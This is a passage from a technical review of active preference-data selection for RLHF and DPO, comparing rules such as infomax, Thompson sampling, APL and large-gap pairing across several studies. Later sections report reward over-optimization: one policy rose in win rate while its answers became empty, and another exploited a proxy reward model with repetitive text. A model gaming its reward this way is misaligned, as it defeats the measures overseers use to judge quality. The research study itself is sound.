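The larger ensemble should also make infomax more reliable. If the members' predictions were independent and normally distributed, a variance estimated from ten members would typically be wrong by about 47%, compared with 14% for 100 members. Infomax picks the pair with the highest estimated variance, so it tends to pick pairs whose variance is overestimated. This risk was greater in 2024, when it searched 4,950 pairs with ten members, than in 2026, when it searched 120 pairs with 100 members.

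Running double Thompson sampling in the 2026 system would show whether the method still has an advantage when the language model changes. The result may depend on the experimental protocol, since both rules performed poorly in a later side-by-side test that used a different protocol.

### Limits of the simulated rater

In each study, the model that supplies the labels also judges the result. The win rate therefore measures how efficiently a system learns the rater's preferences, but not where those preferences differ from people's. If the rater slightly preferred long answers and people did not, a system that learned this preference quickly would achieve a higher win rate without becoming more useful to people. Asghari and colleagues say that Google trained their rater on real human feedback, but they do not report how often it agrees with human choices. A final comparison by people, or even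 by an independently trained reward model, would have provided a partial check.

Neither study selects prompts, so every prompt receives a label, even if all its candidate responses are equally good. Choosing prompts as well could further reduce the number of labels needed if the model learns little from many of the prompts in the pool.

Using fewer labels does not necessarily increase computation by a similar factor. In the 2024 study, 3,000 double Thompson labels require generating 300,000 responses, compared with 60,000 for 30,000 passive labels. In the 2026 study, the infomax version generates about 32 responses per label, including those for the additional unlabelled prompts, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training on 200,000 labels needs 400,000 responses for the rater and roughly as many again to train the language model, or about 800,000 in total. By this rough count,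 the 2026 system does not need to generate more text than offline training to reach the same performance. The count excludes the computation needed to score the responses and update the models.

Outside researchers would find the 2026 result hard to reproduce because Asghari and colleagues do not give the size of the nudge, and both their prompts and their rater are internal to Google. They state that they do not intend to provide enough detail for replication. They developed all four versions by trial and error, so an outside group repeating the work could check whether the offline and online baselines were tuned as much as the infomax version.

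Dwaracherla and colleagues published the earlier study in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They described their algorithms and settings in much more detail than the later study does. Asghari and colleagues group the earlier study with others whose savings they put at two to five times, but they don't explain how that range fits the tenfold saving it reported.

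The Weekly Salt accepts that online training with uncertainty-guided selection saves labels in this simulator, but considers the study weaker evidence that the trend would hold with human raters, other mixtures of prompts or stronger starting models. The review only comments on the published results, so an independent test would still need to rerun the methods, preferably with people judging the finished models.

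## Tests of active selection for direct preference optimization

The Google DeepMind studies measured uncertainty with an ensemble attached to a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, and its implicit reward gives only one predicted preference for each pair of responses. Training several copies of the language model would provide an ensemble but multiply the compute required, so researchers have looked for ways to choose comparisons with less compute. Five papers report gains over random sampling or standard DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* then tested one of their selection rules on newer models and found no consistent advantage.

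### What can replace an ensemble

The proposed rules draw on four quantities:

- Response entropy measures how varied the model's answers to a prompt are.
- The implicit reward margin is the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses. A large margin means that the model confidently predicts which one the rater will choose.
- The gradient of the loss or of the implicit reward indicates how a label would change the model's weights.
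- An information matrix, as in the linear theory, records which kinds of comparison the existing labels already cover.

Entropy and margins take little compute because they depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to its responses, but neither isolates epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem produces high entropy even if the model accurately predicts which poems raters prefer. A margin near zero is as ambiguous as any single prediction of 0.5. An information matrix comes closer to what an ensemble measures, but it relies on a linear approximation to the network.

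### Active preference learning

Muldrew and colleagues call their method active preference learning (APL). One version uses both entropy and margins. When they trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, each round of that version worked as follows:

1. The program draws 8,192 prompts, and the current model writes eight responses to each. The average of −log π(y | x) over the eight is the entropy estimate.
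2. The program keeps the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy, and the model writes a pair of responses to each.
3. The program calculates the margin |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|, where r̂ is the implicit reward, and keeps the 128 pairs with the largest margins.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4 chooses the better response in each pair.
5. The program retrains the model from its original weights on all the labels collected so far.

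Muldrew and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest margins, on which the model is most confident, to find confident mistakes. These mistakes change the model a lot because the size of a DPO update is proportional to the chance of winning that the model gave the losing response. If the model gives response A an 88% chance of winning, a label for A has a weight of 0.12 and a label for B has a weight of 0.88.

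But the program has no way to identify the mistaken predictions in advance. If the model is right about 88% of such pairs, their average weight is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.21, compared with 0.5 for a predicted tie. The average rises above 0.5 only if the model gets more than half of these confident predictions wrong, which is most plausible early in training. Large margins could also help because the model may learn more from a clear difference in quality than from a subtle one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* proposes two rules that favour large predicted quality gaps.

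Muldrew and colleagues checked what their margin rule selected. Under random selection, the model's predictions were spread fairly evenly between confidently wrong and confidently right. The margin rule selected many more confident errors.

They tested APL on two models with about 800 million parameters each, one for completing positive film reviews and one for Reddit summaries. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the reviews with those of the starting model and the summaries with ones that people had written. These are the average win rates over nine runs:

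| Task | Labels | Random | Margin only | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Muldrew and colleagues report an average gain of 1 to 6 percentage points from the margin rule. There was no discernible difference after the first 128 labels, as expected when the implicit reward has not yet been trained on GPT-4's preferences. On film reviews, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random sampling with 768, using about a third fewer labels. The label saving on Reddit is harder to estimate because the win rate under random sampling barely rose between 256 and 512 labels, and most of the averages have a standard error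 of about one point.

Combining entropy with the margin rule helped with the larger sets of film-review labels but not consistently on Reddit summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend the margin rule alone. The margin rule also takes much less computation, requiring 32 generated responses per label with the Reddit settings, compared with 544 for the combined rule.

Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the rater partly for its consistency. Asked to label 50 pairs twice, GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 about 60%. Human raters are often less consistent than GPT-4 was here. When a label is noisy, a confident prediction that conflicts with it may be correct, so the largest updates under the margin rule could come from labelling errors.

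### Labels for near-ties

Ji and colleagues use the same margin in the opposite way. Their method, active direct preference optimization (ADPO), requests a label only when the margin is below a threshold Γ. In their main experiment Γ is 1.5, so ADPO requests a label when the model gives neither response more than about an 82% chance of being preferred. For the other pairs, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. One formula in the paper reverses this condition, but the paper's text and its query counts, which rise with Γ, support the version described here.

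The ADPO experiments started from a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model and a dataset of about 62,000 labelled comparisons. ADPO used 32,000 of the labels and averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, compared with 58.66 for standard DPO using all the labels.

Pseudo-labels, rather than the selection rule, seem to account for ADPO's apparent halving of the labels required. Ji and colleagues also tested ADPO without pseudo-labels, discarding the pairs on which the model was confident. These versions used 38,000 to 43,000 labels and averaged between 58.44 and 58.50, whereas standard DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels taken without any selection. The experiment did not include a version that requested labels at random and used pseudo-labels for everything else, which would show whether choosing near-ties adds anything.

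The benchmark scores are also a poor measure of label savings. Standard DPO gained only 0.06 points from its last 26,000 labels, so almost any method could have scored about as well without them. ADPO's higher average depends on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. ADPO scored 3.6 points above standard DPO on that test, but averaged 0.3 points lower on the other five benchmarks. None of the six benchmarks measures which responses people prefer.

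### Information matrices and gradients

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) apply D-optimal design to DPO in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They treat the features in the language model's last hidden layer as fixed, which makes the difference between two implicit rewards linear in the remaining weights, apart from a known correction for the starting model. The information matrix, including its p(1 − p) weights, then matches the one in the linear theory up to a factor of β². Their algorithm adds one pair at a time.

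Kveton and colleagues proposed two versions. The first, ADPO, requests labels as it goes and updates its estimates of p. It is unrelated to Ji and colleagues' method of the same name. The second, ADPO+, estimates p from all the labels in an existing dataset, then chooses a subset for training. ADPO+ can save computation but not labelling, because people have already labelled the whole dataset.

Kveton and colleagues compared their methods with random sampling, the margin rule from APL, and the rule from Das and colleagues' active preference optimization, which lacks the p(1 − p) weights. They first used artificial preferences derived from image datasets, where their linear assumption holds. On one of these datasets, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to match the lowest maximum error that random sampling reached with 32,768. The version that requests labels never had a higher maximum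 error than any of the three baselines.

The language-model experiment offers much less evidence than the image experiment that active selection saves labels. Kveton and colleagues selected from 5,000 prompts, each with two existing responses, to train the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-3. ADPO+ was clearly the best at assigning high probability to the recorded preferences. The version that requests labels was only among the best three of five methods at the larger sample sizes, and no method had a clear lead in accuracy. Kveton and colleagues suggest that many of the responses were of similar quality, so small changes in the model could reverse its ranking of them.

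In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate how large the DPO gradient would be under each of the two labels a pair could receive. They then rank pairs by the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides an average return by its standard deviation. One version, SHARP, treats the two labels as equally likely, while another, W-SHARP, weights them by the preferences that the implicit reward predicts.

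This ratio is high when the two possible labels would produce updates of similar size. If the model gives one response a 60% chance of winning, the possible update weights are 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ratio is 5. For a 90% prediction, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 and the ratio falls to 1.25. By this calculation, SHARP, like Ji and colleagues' ADPO, favours pairs with predicted win probabilities near 50%.

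Belakaria and colleagues tested the method on models including Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3 with eight billion, using comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. At best, the method improved the win rate against the datasets' preferred responses by 5% over the baseline. The labelling budget was less than 18% of the available comparisons, but this does not mean that the method matched training on the full datasets.

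*ActiveDPO* applies the confidence-width rule to the language model's gradients. For each response, the program computes the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the trainable parameters. The difference between the two responses' gradients replaces the feature difference z in the width formula, and the information matrix V has no p(1 − p) weighting. The program updates V after every selection, even within a batch, so it avoids choosing many near-identical comparisons. The supporting theorem applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and the paper argues that its conclusions extend to transformer language models.

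A full gradient would be as large as the model. *ActiveDPO* therefore uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. It also scales every gradient to length 1. The paper is inconsistent about whether unscaled gradients favour short or long responses, but scaling them improved results on question answering. Each batch of 50 labels requires gradients for 3,000 responses, or 60 per label.

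The experiments used Gemma 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. A public reward model supplied the labels and scored the finished models. *ActiveDPO* reports consistently higher rewards than random sampling, APL and Das and colleagues' rule, but does not report what percentage of labels it saved. In at least one setting, the methods had nearly converged by the last round. The comparison with Das and colleagues' rule favours *ActiveDPO*, because that baseline kept its original responses while the other methods generated new ones each round.

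In these tests, APL did well on Gemma but worse than random sampling on Llama 2, where it started well and then deteriorated. *ActiveDPO* attributes this to the margin rule: early in training, large margins often reveal mistakes, but as the implicit reward improves, they increasingly identify pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

### A null result on newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compared random selection with the version of APL that uses both entropy and margins. It trained Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness data, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Both selection methods used responses from the current model and had the same labelling and training budgets.

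*Random Is Hard to Beat* also varied the judge. It used DeBERTa, a small reward model, for weak supervision; Skywork, a newer reward model, for strong supervision; and Beaver, a reward model for safety. It then tested more capable judges, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each combination of model, data, judge and selection method had three runs.

APL did not consistently improve on random selection in win rate against the starting model. Across the 27 combinations of model, data and judge, random selection had the higher average in 17 and APL in ten. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but random selection was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. On UltraFeedback, with the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5 7B beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons when trained with random selection and 49.0% when trained with APL. On harmlessness,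 with GPT-5 mini as judge, Qwen3 1.7B won 85.1% with random selection and 66.4% with APL.

APL also took about 20.2 times as long as random selection. A full cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs and updating the model averaged 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds. These times exclude human labelling. If the processor cost $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents, which could be worth paying if it saved even one expert comparison. The overhead is hard to justify here because APL did not improve the win rate.

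### Capability collapse

The win rate can rise while the model gets worse. In one run with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, responses became shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. For this reason, *Random Is Hard to Beat* also measured the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks of general ability.

APL's clearest advantage was on harmlessness with Gemma 2B, where it prevented large accuracy losses under two judges. The table includes every combination in which either method lost more than nine percentage points on average.

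| Data | Judge | Model | Change with random selection | Change with APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma 2B | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Gemma 2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | −9.4 | −9.5 |
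| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The paper suggests that APL's filtering may reduce variation between runs when training is fragile. But APL did not protect Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, and in one combination training collapsed only with APL. The averages also depend on very few collapses. With Beaver, Gemma 2B lost 9.6 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one of three runs losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. A few more runs could confirm the apparent protection or remove it.

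### What the null result covers

The experiment is stronger evidence against APL as a default for models of this size than against active selection in general. It did not test selection based on an information matrix, gradients or an ensemble, or a rule that favours near-ties. It also did not test the margin rule on its own, which Muldrew and colleagues had recommended over the combined version. The harmlessness and helpfulness examples come from a single Anthropic dataset, so the evidence covers only two datasets, with no tests on specialist subjects or code. *Random Is Hard to Beat* leaves open whether its result would hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

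The two APL studies also measured performance at different stages. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels. The later experiment used about 10,000, judging by its 625 updates of 64 comparisons each, with every comparison used four times. Its main results compare the finished models, so they could miss an early advantage that later disappeared. The decline that *ActiveDPO* observed on Llama 2 makes this plausible, because a rule that finds mistakes early could select mostly settled comparisons later.

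*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests instead that responses from the current model already resemble the text that training needs to improve, so a random pair is informative and takes almost no computation to select. After strong pretraining, preference training may also mainly adjust style, for which broad coverage of prompts is enough. These points could explain why APL gained so little, but not why it did clearly worse with the GPT-5 judges. APL may have reduced the coverage that random sampling provides. Its entropy estimate sums −log probability over all the words in a response, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers, whether or not the model is uncertain about what raters prefer.

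The experiment also didn't include a version with older responses, which would have shown whether selection failed to help because the responses were fresh. Other studies suggest that fresh responses don't always prevent selection from helping. Muldrew and colleagues and *ActiveDPO* both found gains over random sampling while generating new responses in every round. Asghari and colleagues' infomax system, which measured uncertainty with an ensemble instead of entropy or margins, also outperformed random pairs of fresh responses, although only with a simulated rater.

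## A side-by-side test of rules for pairing responses

Infomax beat random pairs in one Google DeepMind study but did much worse than double Thompson sampling in another. The margin rule helped in some DPO experiments and not in others. These experiments used different models, raters and measures of success, so we can't tell from them whether it is best to label the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, the two responses that seem best, or two responses that differ greatly in quality.

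*ActiveUltraFeedback*, a 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, tests rules of all three kinds on the same prompts and responses. Pairs with large quality differences produced much better DPO models than random pairs did, which seems to conflict with the theory that favours near-ties.

### The shared protocol

The main experiment takes about 60,000 prompts from *UltraFeedback* (2023). Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt. The program then works through the prompts in batches of 64:

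1. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts the reward of all 30 responses to each prompt. The members' average is the estimated reward r, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty σ.
2. The rule under test picks one pair of responses per prompt.
3. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, decides which response in the pair is better.
4. The program updates the ensemble using the labels collected so far.

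The ensemble takes its features from a frozen Skywork reward model, so it starts with knowledge of preferences that isn't reflected in the label counts. The judge scores each response separately, from 1 to 5, for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average is preferred. The judge agreed with 62.7% of a set of human annotations from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

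To evaluate each rule, the researchers train two new models, both starting from Tulu 3 8B, on the pairs it selected. One is a language model trained with DPO and tested on mathematics, instruction following, common misconceptions and AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates on general instructions. The other is a reward model tested on RewardBench 2. A separate ensemble guided the selection, so the test measures how useful the pairs are to other models.

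### Rules that look for large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two rules, which use a lower bound r − βσ and an upper bound r + βσ on each response's reward. Here β sets the width of the interval. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB involves no random draws. It picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap,

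(r₁ + βσ₁) − (r₂ − βσ₂),

which is the upper bound of one response minus the lower bound of the other. Suppose a prompt has four responses:

| Response | Estimated reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

DeltaUCB pairs A with D, and the optimistic gap between them is 4.8. DRTS also picks D as the worse response, and pairs it with A about 78% of the time and with B otherwise. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because no draw for C or D can exceed a draw for A or B. Infomax compares C with D, because under the bounds C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 50% to 98%.

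The ETH version of infomax differs from Google DeepMind's, which measures how much the members' predicted preferences vary. Suppose every member gives two identical responses equal rewards, but the members disagree about what that reward is. Google DeepMind's version finds no variance. The ETH version combines the two responses' separate uncertainties, so with σ = 0.5 and β = 2 it puts the win probability anywhere between 12% and 88%. It could therefore request a label that provides no information, and its results are only weak evidence about Google DeepMind's version.

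The comparison also includes rules that do not use the ensemble. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. It assumes that the larger model's response is better, so it needs no judge.

### Gains for language models and reward models

The table shows the average judge score of the preferred response, the average gap between the two responses, and the gains over the starting model. The benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.05 is five percentage points.

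| Rule | Score of preferred response | Score gap | Mean gain of DPO model | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

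The researchers used repeated runs to set thresholds for a significant difference of 0.008 for the DPO mean and 0.02 for RewardBench 2. For DPO, DRTS and DeltaUCB clearly beat random pairs and do not differ significantly from each other. DeltaQwen beats both by a small margin, although it uses no labels. Infomax and double Thompson sampling do worse than random pairs. For reward models, infomax falls just short of a significant gain over random pairs, double Thompson sampling is significantly worse, and DeltaQwen scores far lower.

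The DPO result is better supported than the reward-model result. When the researchers repeated selection and training with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, still more than twice the 0.046 from random pairs. On RewardBench 2, however, the gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs. The researchers had also used benchmark performance to tune the ensemble's settings separately for each active rule and each use, which may have inflated the original scores.

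Much of the DPO gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where scores rose far more than on the other benchmarks. Excluding it shrinks the advantage, but the mean gain in the main comparison is still 0.083 for DRTS and 0.077 for DeltaQwen, against 0.036 for random pairs.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* also tests IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use different losses. DRTS's lead over random pairs falls from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The last figure is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs. A developer using SimPO would have much less reason to adopt DRTS than the DPO results suggest.

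### Why two good responses can make a poor pair

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes.

Geng and colleagues used a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two taught it to write more headings, and the average rose to 81.1, far beyond the examples. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. DPO could amplify an irrelevant difference between preferred and rejected responses in the same way.

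In a more practical test, Geng and colleagues took the Tulu 3 8B model that *ActiveUltraFeedback* later used and trained it to prefer responses from a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which had cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0. GPT-4o judged the larger Qwen model's response to be better 80.5% of the time.

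Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Training on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse, and the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

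The same problem could explain why double Thompson sampling did poorly in the ETH comparison. It found excellent responses, but the rejected ones scored 4.58 on average, compared with 4.86 for the preferred ones. Comparing two strong candidates helps when a system only has to show a user the best response. But DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected response, so that response needs to be worse in some useful respect.

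Infomax had a different weakness in that it disproportionately selected small, older models. The ensemble was most uncertain about these models because they sometimes answered well and often failed, whereas the largest models almost always received high scores. Infomax's pairs therefore had weak preferred responses as well as small gaps.

The plateau at 0.55 does not hold in the ETH experiment. Random pairs already had an average gap of 0.96, yet DRTS gained far more with a gap of 2.78. The studies used different judges, and many random pairs may have had almost no gap despite the average. Geng and colleagues' pairs also always contrast the same two models, which may give DPO a more consistent direction to learn. That consistency could also explain why DeltaQwen's reward model is weak, since it was trained on only two models' responses. The ETH researchers likewise attribute the weakness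 to a lack of diversity.

### One-sixth of the labels, but more responses

According to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match a model trained on the full original dataset.

The program needs fewer labels than random pairing but more generated text. It needs 30 responses to a prompt before it can choose two, so 10,000 labels require 300,000 responses, while labelling 60,000 random pairs requires 120,000. Using only the five largest and five smallest models would reduce the 300,000 responses to 100,000. On the full prompt set, DRTS gained 0.090 with those ten models and 0.112 with all 30, but the researchers do not report whether 10,000 labels would be enough with the smaller pool.

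The experiment saved no labelling work because the researchers, in order to compare many rules, generated every response and had the judge score all of them before selection began. They estimate 600 GPU hours for generating the responses, another 600 for the judge scores, and 32 for the active-learning loop. In ordinary use, the judge would score only the selected pairs, which would remove most of the scoring time but leave the generation time unchanged. Such savings matter most if human experts supply the labels, but the study did not test human raters.

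### Choosing prompts by preference variance

All the rules in the ETH comparison pick a pair for every prompt. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, instead ask which prompts are worth using. They generate several responses to a prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and calculate the Bradley-Terry win probability for every pair. Preference variance is the variance of these probabilities, whose average is always 0.5.

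With two responses and a reward gap of 0.2, the preference probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and the variance is 0.0025. With a gap of 2, they are 0.88 and 0.12 and the variance is 0.145. High preference variance therefore means a prompt produces responses of clearly different quality. The variance is between pairs of responses rather than between members of an ensemble, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

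Guo and colleagues argue that prompts with low preference variance can produce only small updates in DPO. Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient by a constant times the cube root of this variance, calculated from the model's own implicit rewards. Taken literally, the bound cannot hold at the start of ordinary DPO training, when every implicit reward is zero. The variance would be zero for every prompt, so the gradient would also be zero and training would never begin. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

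In those experiments, Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on half of the prompts in a dataset, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Models trained on the half with the highest preference variance beat those trained on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They also beat models trained on the half with the largest reward gaps between any two responses, by 1.0 to 2.0 points in unadjusted win rate across six combinations of dataset and reward model. The reward gap depends only on the two most extreme responses to a prompt, while preference variance depends on the whole set.

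In another test, which used the existing pairs in UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for training on all prompts. Guo and colleagues call these labels human annotations, but *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) explains that GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. The result therefore shows that a small set of AI-labelled prompts can work as well as the full set, but it doesn't test whether this selection method reduces the need for human labels.

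### Large gaps and near-ties

Zhao and Jun's near-tie rule is designed to rank every pair correctly, so a label for an obvious winner adds little. DPO can still benefit from that label, because the language model being trained may not yet favor the response that the reward ensemble confidently predicts will win. At the start of DPO training, every label has a weight of 0.5, however obvious the winner. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, a theoretical paper from 2025, reaches a conclusion closer to the ETH results. It shows that DPO converges faster on pairs with large reward margins when the policy's own probabilities differ in the same direction.

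The ETH results support this distinction between goals. Infomax was worse than random pairs for DPO but not for reward models. DeltaQwen was best for DPO and worst for reward models. But the experiment did not include a rule designed to select near-ties. Double Thompson sampling produced small gaps only as a by-product of choosing strong responses, so the poor reward model it led to does not refute Zhao and Jun's theory.

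One DPO study appears to favour small gaps. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a separate, already preference-trained model to rank labelled pairs by the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They keep the 10% with the smallest values. They report that this beat five other selection methods and outperformed training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

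Qi and colleagues use the signed gap, so their method does not always favor near-ties. A pair with a gap of −3 ranks ahead of one with a gap of 0. A negative gap means the model's prediction contradicts the label, so the selected pairs can include confident mistakes, like those Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find with large margins. Because the method needs the label to calculate the sign, it can reduce training costs but cannot be used to choose which pairs to label.

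Label noise may explain part of the conflict. Raters pick the worse response more often when the reward gap is small. Near-tie theory allows for these errors with many related labels, whereas the ETH pipeline collects one per prompt. The pipeline's judge also errs differently from raters because it compares two fixed scores. A slight bias towards long answers could therefore decide many near-ties in the same direction, and repeating the comparison would not correct it.

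*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports a similar result and suggests that noise in the judge's scores explains it. The paper compares training on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with judge-score gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1. The trained models scored 83.2, 82.9 and 80.9, respectively, on one measure of whether responses satisfied the user's constraints. The paper's explanation is that occasional judging errors are less likely to reverse a large gap, but this comparison changes the gap and the likely error rate together. Separating their effects would require adding known amounts of noise to pairs with the same gap, which none of these studies reports doing.

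When the ETH team restricted DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, its DPO gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, because strong models alone left too little contrast for a rule that depends on large gaps. With the 15 smallest models, the gain was 0.073.

Large gaps can still help when all the responses come from one model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained on pairs from chosen positions in the score distribution. For Llama 3 8B, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2. When the worse response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%.

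Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which gives the largest possible gap, did about three points worse than the best pairing. Its results stalled or declined as the number of responses per prompt grew from 5 to 200. Xiao and colleagues found that these extreme pairs produced the lowest training loss, which could be a sign of overfitting. They recommend pairing the best of all the responses with the worst of only five, which keeps a substantial gap without training against the rarest failures.

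## Tests of ensembles and Bayesian reward models against over-optimization

A program that picks the highest-scoring of 200 responses tends to pick one that the reward model overrates. A developer can reduce this problem by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score. The penalty may allow more optimization before the reward model's errors start to make the policy worse, though it doesn't directly save any labels.

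### The gold-model test

To measure over-optimization with people, researchers would have to pay for new judgments at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a cheaper substitute in 2023:

1. A large "gold" reward model takes the place of human raters and labels pairs of responses.
2. Researchers train a smaller "proxy" reward model on those labels.
3. They optimize the policy against the proxy and track the gold model's score of its responses.

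If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows an extreme case. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, an over-trained model drifted into repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The proxy model scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

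Researchers optimize against the proxy reward model in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses to each prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization, usually expressed as a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself and usually moves it much further from the initial policy.

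Ordinary random error in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. The gold score then rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so it keeps improving as n grows. It falls only if some bad responses have very large errors, and stronger optimization is more likely to find those responses.

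### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the rewards r₁, …, r_k that k ensemble members give a response:

- The mean is r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ.
- Worst-case optimization takes the minimum, min rᵢ.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)².

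The table applies them to three hypothetical responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Rewards from five members | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
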